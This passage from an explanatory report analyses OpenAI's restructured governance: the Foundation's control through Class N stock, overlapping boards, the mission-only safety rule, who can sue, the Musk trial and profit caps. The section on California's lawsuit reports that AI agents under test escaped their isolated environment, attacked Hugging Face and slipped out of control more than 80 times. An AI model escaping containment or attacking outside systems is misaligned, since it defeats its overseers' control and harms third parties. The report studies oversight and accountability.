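Holders of ordinary shares can also vote to remove directors. The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found the reason in OpenAI Group's charter, which also allows shareholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

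If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% to keep a director, removal needs the support of roughly nine-tenths of the other shares, because it takes about 67% of all votes and the other shareholders hold 74%. Microsoft could block removal by siding with the Foundation, which would leave at most 47% of the votes in favour. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, about three-quarters of the other shares would be enough. Even if investors removed a director they thought too devoted to the mission, the Foundation alone would choose the replacement.

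A larger weakness is that the Foundation can give up the Class N stock. The memorandum leaves that decision entirely to the Foundation's board. Without the stock, the Foundation would lose both its appointment power and its say over the six actions, because both last only while it holds the stock. The attorneys general would also lose much of their influence over the business, because they exercise it largely by supervising the Foundation.

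The board could not lawfully give up the stock on a whim, because its directors would still owe fiduciary duties to the mission and the attorneys general could sue if they breached them. Doing so is not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice, but it would very probably count as a change of control, which is on the list. The board could have a good reason to do it, such as handing the company to a public body, or a bad one, such as getting a better price from a buyer who wants full control.

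### Two boards with mostly the same people

Under the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The restructuring agreements bar the committee's chair from serving on OpenAI Group's board, though he can attend its meetings as an observer.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that both men's companies are OpenAI customers, important enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. After they joined, nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on both boards, three months before the deadline for having a second nonprofit-only director.

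The Foundation appointed that second director, Paul Christiano, in September. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a member of its own board and a non-voting observer on the company's, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

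In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He adds that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

His appointment brought the Foundation's board to eleven members. The nine directors who sit on both boards are Bret Taylor, who chairs both; Sam Altman; Adam D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; Nicole Seligman; Vélez; and Vince.

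It is less clear whether Christiano's appointment satisfies the agreement with California. Paragraph 14 of the memorandum gave OpenAI one year to have "at least one current NFP [not-for-profit] director", in addition to the safety committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means in office at the deadline of 28 October 2026. If it means in office when the parties signed in October 2025, he does not qualify, and one of the directors from that time should have left the company's board by the deadline.

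The stricter reading fits the words better, because "current" adds nothing if any director in office at the deadline counts. It also matches OpenAI's explanation that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, a word that describes an existing director giving up a seat more naturally than a newcomer. Delaware's condition is easier to meet. As the Delaware Department of Justice summarised it, the Foundation needed at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano are two such directors.

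California's attorney general could ask the San Francisco court to settle the question, but might see little reason to, because a new director with no seat on the company's board probably serves the clause's purpose at least as well as one who has just given up a seat. Not For Private Gain itself had urged OpenAI in November 2025 to appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise. If one of the nine directors who sit on both boards also left the company's board, three of the Foundation's eleven directors would serve only the nonprofit, and the other eight would still have duties to the company.

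### A worked case: replacing the chief executive

Suppose some of the Foundation's directors conclude that the mission requires a new chief executive. Their reason is the company's lobbying, a subject on which OpenAI Group's directors may weigh profits against the mission. (On safety and security they must consider only the mission.)

The Foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, because that power belongs to OpenAI Group's board. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's account of documents from the Musk trial, reports that the company's bylaws now require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to vote for dismissal. Eight of OpenAI Group's nine directors are not employees, so dismissal takes six votes and three of the eight can block it. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. The new rule would still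 have allowed Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted to remove him.

Now suppose only four of the eight want to remove the chief executive, and Kolter and Christiano, who sit on the Foundation's board, agree with them. The four lose the vote on the company's board, but they also sit on the Foundation's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, those six can replace two of their opponents on the company's board, which can then vote again.

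| Step | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board votes on dismissal | 4 of 8 | 6 | Fails |
| Foundation's board votes to replace two company directors | 6 of 11 | 6 | Passes |
| OpenAI Group's board votes again, with two new members who favour dismissal | 6 of 8 | 6 | Passes |

So the Class N stock matters even though the boards overlap, because it lets four dual-board directors do what would otherwise take six. The number of nonprofit-only directors matters too. Before Christiano joined, Kolter would have needed five dual-board directors to get a majority of ten. With Christiano, the two of them still need four, each of whom also owes duties to the company.

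The four must put the mission first as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must balance it against shareholders' returns on matters such as lobbying. Suppose they expect the dismissal to cut the company's value by a tenth. At the $852 billion valuation reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), shareholders would lose about $85 billion. A charity's directors could accept that loss for the sake of the mission, while a company's directors might reasonably refuse. The same four people would have to make both judgements, possibly on the same day. Even Kolter and Christiano would have some reason to hesitate, because the Foundation's 26% stake would lose about $22 billion that could have been spent on charitable work.

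Recusal, or stepping out of a decision in which one has a personal interest, would not solve this. If all nine dual-board directors stepped aside, two people would be left to decide who runs OpenAI. The restructuring agreements instead require dual-board directors to take annual training on the duties they owe to each organisation. Training may help them remember which role they are in, but it cannot make their judgment in one role independent of the other. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer give the training, so a company officer helps teach the directors who supervise the company what duties they owe it and the nonprofit.

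The arithmetic also leaves out the pressures that reversed the 2023 dismissal. Class N stock does not stop employees from resigning or a large investor from offering them jobs. Many current and former employees own ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, so they would have a financial stake in who leads the company.

### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The November 2023 dismissal of Altman is a weak counterexample because he returned within days. *Transformer's What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, concluded from the events of 2023 that there is a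 limit to how far any governance mechanism can restrain the profit motive.

Not For Private Gain goes further, arguing that the power to appoint and remove company directors does little for the public if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company. The power would then mainly protect company directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity as a defence against an unwanted takeover bid by Musk. That would be a commercial reason for Class N stock. Management may value the stock for reasons unrelated to the mission, but those reasons would also give it an incentive to keep the stock in place.

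Critics also cite Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain sees a worrying gap between this description and the restructuring agreements. The question was about research, which nobody expects the Foundation to do. But the Foundation also appoints the whole board of one of the world's most valuable companies, so "grantmaking organization" is a strange description for its chair to give.

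The Foundation's staffing fits his description. As of September 2026 it had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on its staff worked on overseeing the company. But the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation lacks people to oversee the company, it is probably because its directors have not asked for them.

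Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, was more favourable, judging the nonprofit's control stronger than in earlier proposals. That is clearly right about the December 2024 plan, which would have left the charity with no special power. But Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a significant downgrade from OpenAI's previous structure, in which the charity managed the business directly. It also identifies one possible gain, since the attorneys general now have specific commitments to enforce and regular meetings with both organisations, whereas before they had only their general powers over charities.

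OpenAI argues that having the same people on both boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The concern about fragmentation has some merit. The directors who dismissed Altman complained that management had not kept them informed, and people who sit on the company's board at least receive its papers and can question its managers. A fully separate charity board could have great power but know little about what was happening inside the company.

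But Foundation directors don't need a vote on the company's board to be well informed. Kolter can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information board members regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. OpenAI could give the same access to more nonprofit-only directors. The worry about fragmentation is therefore a good reason to let Foundation directors attend the company's board meetings, but a much weaker reason for nine of the eleven to owe duties to the company.

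Overall, the Foundation's legal control of the company looks real but is largely untested. There is no public sign that the Foundation has removed a company director, or refused to appoint one, against management's wishes since the restructuring. The most useful change would probably be a Foundation board on which most directors do not also sit on the company's board. If all nine directors who sit on both boards kept both seats, that would take eight more appointments, for a majority of ten out of nineteen. It would be quicker for four of the nine to give up their company seats, which would give directors who serve only on the Foundation's board six of the eleven votes.

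### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in June 2026. O'Brien reported that the company had not decided on timing then, saying some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

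A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control. The memorandum contains no exemption for listed companies, and OpenAI Group could sell ordinary shares to the public while the Foundation kept the Class N stock. Investors accepted a similar structure when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, a trust can appoint most of Anthropic's directors, and the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general matters.

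The risk of a stock market listing is that investors or their bankers ask for changes to the share structure as a condition of the sale. A listing is not one of the six actions that need the Foundation's approval, but giving new shareholders a vote on directors generally would need it. Removing the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would also require notice to California's attorney general. The Foundation could refuse such changes, but the directors who sit on both boards would be weighing the charity's power against a sale that the company might badly want. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after a listing, and wants the Foundation to publish any approval it gives.

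Issuing new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake slowly. An issue of $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce a 26% stake to a little under 25.6%. The Foundation's voting weight would fall much faster if it sold its own shares to pay for grants, which a listing would make easier. It would keep the Class N stock, but the other shareholders could then remove directors more easily.

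A public share price would also immediately show the financial cost of defying management. In November 2023, investors had to rely on phone calls and threats of legal action. If OpenAI were listed and its board dismissed the chief executive, the directors and every employee shareholder could see the company's value fall within minutes.

However, a listing would make some of the arrangement public. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus and file their charter, their bylaws and their most important contracts with the SEC. Investors and the public could then read the rule on dismissing the chief executive, which outsiders now know mainly from documents in the Musk case. Bracy has called on the SEC to get involved before OpenAI lists.

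## The duty to put the mission first, and who can enforce it

The Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, but Delaware law and the company's charter set the goals they must pursue. On most matters, directors must balance OpenAI's mission against shareholders' returns, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The safety and security rule is very strict for a company with outside investors, though few people could ask a court to enforce it. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the safety of its testing was brought under other laws.

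### What the directors of a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware's corporation statute requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' returns, the public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. It does not rank these or specify how much weight each should get.

In practice, the law allows a PBC's directors to put the mission first but rarely requires them to. Under the statute, their decision on how to balance competing interests satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Directors who read a worrying safety report and then put earnings first would usually pass this test, as would directors who gave up a large profit for the public's sake.

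Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. If that is right, a duty to balance the mission against financial interests adds little, and the mission can prevail only where directors may not consider those interests at all.

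### The rule on safety and security

OpenAI Group's charter has a rule of this kind. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the charter must require the company's board to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers everything members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. It relies on a section of Delaware law that lets a charter change how a board runs the company. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a clause would survive a shareholder challenge.

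*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reports that Page Hedley called the rule and the SSC's power to halt a release the two "silver linings" of the restructuring. Hedley is a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain campaign.

The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, gives a slightly wider version of the rule that covers issues related to the enterprise "and its technology", but the boundary between safety and business remains unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The campaign asked the company to publish the relevant wording of its contract with the Foundation, which gives the SSC a right to approve safety decisions.

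The rule also applies only to directors and committee members. Employees decide how to test an unreleased model, how closely to watch it and whether to stop a test that is going wrong. If an engineer makes one of these decisions to save money, no director has broken the rule unless the board knew about it or failed to set up a system for reporting such decisions to it.

### A hard case: releasing a model early to match a rival

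Suppose a competitor releases a stronger model, and OpenAI Group's managers want to respond by releasing their own three weeks early, which would mean dropping the last round of safety tests. Waiting would cost $1 billion in sales. The tests completed so far have found no risk above the company's own limits.

One director might say that the release date is a commercial matter as long as the model stays within those limits. The board would then balance the mission against returns and take the $1 billion into account. Another might answer that fewer tests mean a greater chance of missing a danger, so the whole decision is a safety issue.

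The second director has the better argument if the SSC reviews the release, because the rule covers all of the committee's decisions and the board's decisions on the same matters. The committee can also halt a model that is within the company's risk limits, so staying within them does not make a release purely commercial. The answer is less clear if managers never tell the committee about the new date, or if a decision affects safety only indirectly, such as moving computing power from safety research to a new product.

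The classification determines which reasons the directors may rely on:

| Reason for releasing early | If it is a business decision | If it is a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting would cost $1 billion in sales | Counts | Does not count |
| A delay would lower the company's valuation before a stock-market listing | Counts | Does not count |
| Users would otherwise turn to a less safe model | Counts | Counts |
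| The extra sales would pay for safety research | Counts | Arguable |

Even if everyone agreed that this was a safety decision, the directors could still approve the early release. They might sincerely believe that humanity is better off if people use OpenAI's model rather than a more careless competitor's. They could also argue that the revenue would serve the mission by paying for research. The rule restricts directors' reasons rather than their decisions, and people who want something for commercial reasons can often find a mission-related reason too.

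The duty to put the mission first could still affect how a board behaves. A board paper that gave lost sales as a reason to drop safety tests would be unremarkable at most companies, but at OpenAI it could be evidence of a breach. Directors who know this may ask for a better argument, or they may simply leave the sales figures out of the paper.

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles and not its legal charter, suggests that the mission will sometimes require OpenAI not to match a rival. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Delaware's attorney general required OpenAI to use the Charter's principles as a condition of the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's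 certificate of incorporation. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

### Whether the mission lost its reference to safety

If directors may consider only the mission, its exact wording matters. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (February 2026) presented the deletion, together with the new structure, as a test of whether AI would serve society or shareholders. The change appeared in OpenAI's Form 990, the annual return in which American charities briefly describe their mission to the tax authority. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed the form nine times and changed its mission statement six times, removing the last references to safety in the 2025 form.

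The tax filings did change, but they do not set the mission. A charity's legal purpose is stated in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written while the campaign was still trying to stop the restructuring, quotes the purpose in OpenAI's certificate as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which also lacks the word "safely". The memorandum kept the mission as the certificate stated it and required OpenAI Group to adopt an identical one. So the new tax form brought OpenAI's description of itself closer to its legal purpose and removed nothing from the directors' duty.

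Critics have a better case about emphasis. OpenAI described its mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity" in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, whose consent it was seeking, but left the word "safe" out of a routine filing.

A court would probably read safety into the mission anyway, since AI that caused a disaster would not benefit humanity. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" (quoted in Obsolete). Still, a director can more easily argue that people also benefit from getting powerful AI sooner if the mission does not mention safety.

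The certificate can change too. According to KTVU, the jury in the Musk trial heard that OpenAI had amended it to remove the aim of making its technology open source. The memorandum says the Foundation's mission will stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which is weaker than a promise never to change it. The attorney general must get notice of a change to the company's mission, but not of a change to the Foundation's. But the two missions are supposed to be identical, so OpenAI could hardly change one without the other.

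### Who has standing to sue

Someone who can prove that OpenAI's directors broke their duty still needs standing, which is the legal right to bring that particular claim.

**Shareholders.** In Delaware, only shareholders who hold at least 2% of a PBC's shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the duty to balance. At OpenAI's reported $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion of shares. An employee with a $50 million stake would need to join with about 340 colleagues who each held as much. The threshold for a listed company is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less, so a stock-market listing would allow thousands of investors to sue instead of only the largest shareholders.

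It is unclear whether this threshold would apply to a suit over the mission-only rule, which replaces balancing on safety matters. If not, even a small shareholder could try to sue. But shareholders have little reason to sue directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, unless they bought their shares with the mission in mind or expected an accident to destroy the company's value.

The Foundation held 26% of the shares at the restructuring, well above the threshold for suing. It can also sue under its contract with OpenAI Group if the company ignores the SSC. Replacing the company's directors would be simpler in practice. Either a lawsuit or a replacement needs a vote of the Foundation's board, and nine of its eleven members would be voting on their own conduct as company directors.

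**Donors.** A donor who makes an outright gift to an American charity generally cannot sue later over how the charity uses it. Donors have a better chance if they attached conditions to the gift or reserved a right to enforce them.

**The public.** The Foundation exists for the benefit of all humanity, but that does not allow any member of the public to sue it. Courts generally leave it to the attorney general to enforce a charity's purpose. Otherwise anyone who disagreed with a charity could take it to court, and the charity would have to spend its money on lawyers. Similarly, under Delaware's statute, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

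People harmed by OpenAI's models can sue for their own losses, but they can't sue to make the directors follow the mission. Beyond that, members of the public can only ask an official to act. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, publicised a coalition's letter asking California's attorney general to examine whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments in the memorandum, but he was free to decline.

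The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose. In an earlier letter, Not For Private Gain warned them that this authority extended only to the nonprofit's board, so it would be inadequate if the nonprofit had too little power over the company. The campaign says that under the final terms, the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation's directors retained company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

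Other states have no special role in supervising the Foundation, but they can use their own consumer laws. Florida's attorney general sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in June 2026. In August, fifteen states led by Iowa demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

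### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit shows how far a donor can get in trying to enforce this duty. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping gains that it would be unfair to keep). He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting. The damages at stake were about $150 billion, which Musk's lawyers said he would give to the Foundation.

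OpenAI argued that policing the charity was the job of the attorneys general who had approved the restructuring, and that Musk was trying to take it over (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*). Obsolete wrote that the judge had made clear she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing.

The case went to trial in spring 2026. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had put no restrictions on his donations, and that any charitable trust ended when he stopped giving in September 2020. She also pointed out that two attorneys general already oversaw the Foundation.

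On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, missing the two- to three-year time limits for his claims. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

Because the verdict rested on timing, the court did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether the restructured company was serving its mission. The case also did not test the mission-only rule. No ruling on Musk's planned appeal had been reported by early December 2026, and even a successful appeal might only reopen the question of timing.

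The outcome is discouraging for donors who want to enforce a charity's mission. Because a charity can drift from its purpose over many years, a donor may struggle to prove harm early on, but may run out of time to sue while waiting for clear evidence. The verdict does not, however, bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

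Six months later, on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit followed an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring that it did not provide. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. The state argues that OpenAI exposed anyone with an internet-connected computer to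 attack by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous.

The complaint says that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event and that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, notes that Bonta's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". It also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. No court has yet tested these allegations, although the number comes from OpenAI itself if the complaint reports it correctly.

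California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the danger, give up profits from the conduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, changing its practices and losing the profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

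OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Similar problems at other companies may be relevant to what safeguards were reasonable, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. The state also disputes that OpenAI cooperated. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

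The lawsuit's legal claims do not depend on the restructuring agreements. The caption cites only the two California laws. In the opening summary, California accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading people about its safeguards, but does not mention the memorandum or the mission-only rule. California could have made much the same claims against an AI company with no nonprofit. It could still use the memorandum as evidence, for example of what the Foundation had promised to oversee.

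The Foundation is a defendant, but the opening paragraphs treat it and the company together as "OpenAI" and do not accuse the Foundation's directors of failing to supervise the company. This is a notable choice by the California Attorney General, who negotiated the nonprofit's powers. When the restructuring took effect, his *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

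### What the agreements offer an enforcer

The memorandum would probably have been harder to enforce. The San Francisco court can hear disputes under it, but the memorandum specifies no penalties or other consequences if OpenAI breaks a promise. The attorney general would have to ask the court for a suitable remedy, most likely an order to comply, and OpenAI would risk a fine for contempt only if it disobeyed the order. Damages would be hard to calculate because the state loses no money when a board considers the wrong things.

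Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. OpenAI Group did not sign it, although many of the promises concern what the company will do. The nonprofit agreed that the company's charter contains the mission-only rule, but did not guarantee that every director would obey it. If company directors secretly weighed profits in a safety decision, the attorney general's clearest option would be to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their own duty by letting it happen. He would have to prove what the company's directors were thinking and that the Foundation should have acted.

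The consumer law avoids most of these difficulties. It applies directly to the company and carries fixed penalties, and the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The law also gives some legal force to voluntary safety policies, because a company that advertises a safeguard and does not provide it may have deceived its customers. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

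The memorandum works best for commitments that an outsider can check. A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had published its annual report on progress towards the mission, put only independent directors on its audit committee, or kept the SSC's chair off the company's board. It would be much harder to tell whether the board had ignored profits when it approved a model.

Enforcing the duty to put the mission first requires minutes, board papers and messages. The memorandum entitles Attorney General Bonta to meet senior company staff at least every quarter, and requires OpenAI to work with his office to provide timely information about its operations. He has a clear right to demand further information only when OpenAI proposes a change such as a sale of control, not after a safety incident. In September 2026, he had to use a subpoena to find out about the losses of control.

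## Sharing the profits with the public

OpenAI has promised to share its financial gains with the public in two different ways. Under the design it adopted in 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring removed these caps and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. The public gets more under the new design than under the old one if OpenAI does fairly well, but much less if it becomes enormously profitable.

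### The profit caps

OpenAI (2019) called its new for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Employees' returns had caps too. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

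The later caps are less clear, because OpenAI negotiated them with each investor separately. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the original cap rise over time.

The caps were terms in OpenAI's agreements with its investors, who stood to gain from their removal. The nonprofit agreed to take shares instead, and the attorneys general did not object, so nobody was left to defend the caps. The 100x cap may have been close to taking effect by the time of the restructuring, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would have reached the cap at $300 billion, or somewhat more after allowing for shares issued since.

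### One investment under both designs

Suppose a single investor puts $1 billion into an AI company, which divides all the profit it pays out between that investor and a nonprofit. With a 100x cap, the investor gets the first $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the rest. If the nonprofit instead holds 26% of the company as ordinary equity, it gets 26% of every dollar paid out from the start.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
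|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two designs are equally good for the public when total profit is about 1.35 times the most that investors could receive under their caps. OpenAI had many investors with different caps, so outsiders cannot work out its real break-even point. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, the old design would have been better for the public only if OpenAI paid out more than about $1.35 trillion.

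The example omits some details that favour one side or the other. The charity reportedly had about 2% of the equity before the restructuring, which would have brought it $1 billion in the first row. The Foundation's right to extra shares could raise its portion, but the Foundation would need 99% of the company to match the cap in the last row. Total profit might also differ between the two designs, since some investors might have refused to fund a company that limited their returns.

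The nonprofit can also get money sooner than it could under the caps. It might have waited decades then, whereas now it can sell shares before the company has made any profit. Not For Private Gain accepts that this lets the nonprofit start spending sooner, but objects to losing the caps because they limited investors' influence in a future where OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. Planning for $10 trillion in profit would be absurd for most companies, but it is less so for one trying to build AI that can do most of what people do, and the caps were meant for that outcome. The nonprofit exchanged a claim on most of an enormous fortune for a quarter of whatever OpenAI turns out to be worth, which is a safer asset but protects much less against AI wealth ending up with a few shareholders.

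### What the Foundation owns and spends

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported from a new tax filing that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a breakdown of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

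The Foundation's stake has since grown in value. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at roughly $190 billion if all the shares sold in that round were new, and at $221.5 billion if the Foundation still had its full 26%.

OpenAI's nonprofit spent little for years. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit arm took over most of the staff, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, nearly all of it through a fund for community groups.

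When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and help society cope with them. OpenAI gave no deadline. In March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money would go to life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Plans included research on Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets, biosecurity, and studies of how AI affects children.

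According to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars (*OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列*, 2026). It has met the March target if commitments count, but is probably some way short if only payments do.

The $25 billion is a much looser promise. The restructuring agreements do not require the Foundation to spend any particular amount, and at $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

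### The 5% rule

American law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. A private foundation must spend about 5% of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) explains that this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* (Aprill) concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, which some commentators speculated had turned it into a private foundation.

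Besides affecting grants, reclassification as a private foundation might require the Foundation to give up some of its OpenAI shares or its control of the company. Tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

The rule is still a useful yardstick for how much a large charity can reasonably spend:

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
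|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Minimum planned for the year from March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Payout if the 5% rule applied | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| The whole $25 billion commitment | $25 billion | 15% |

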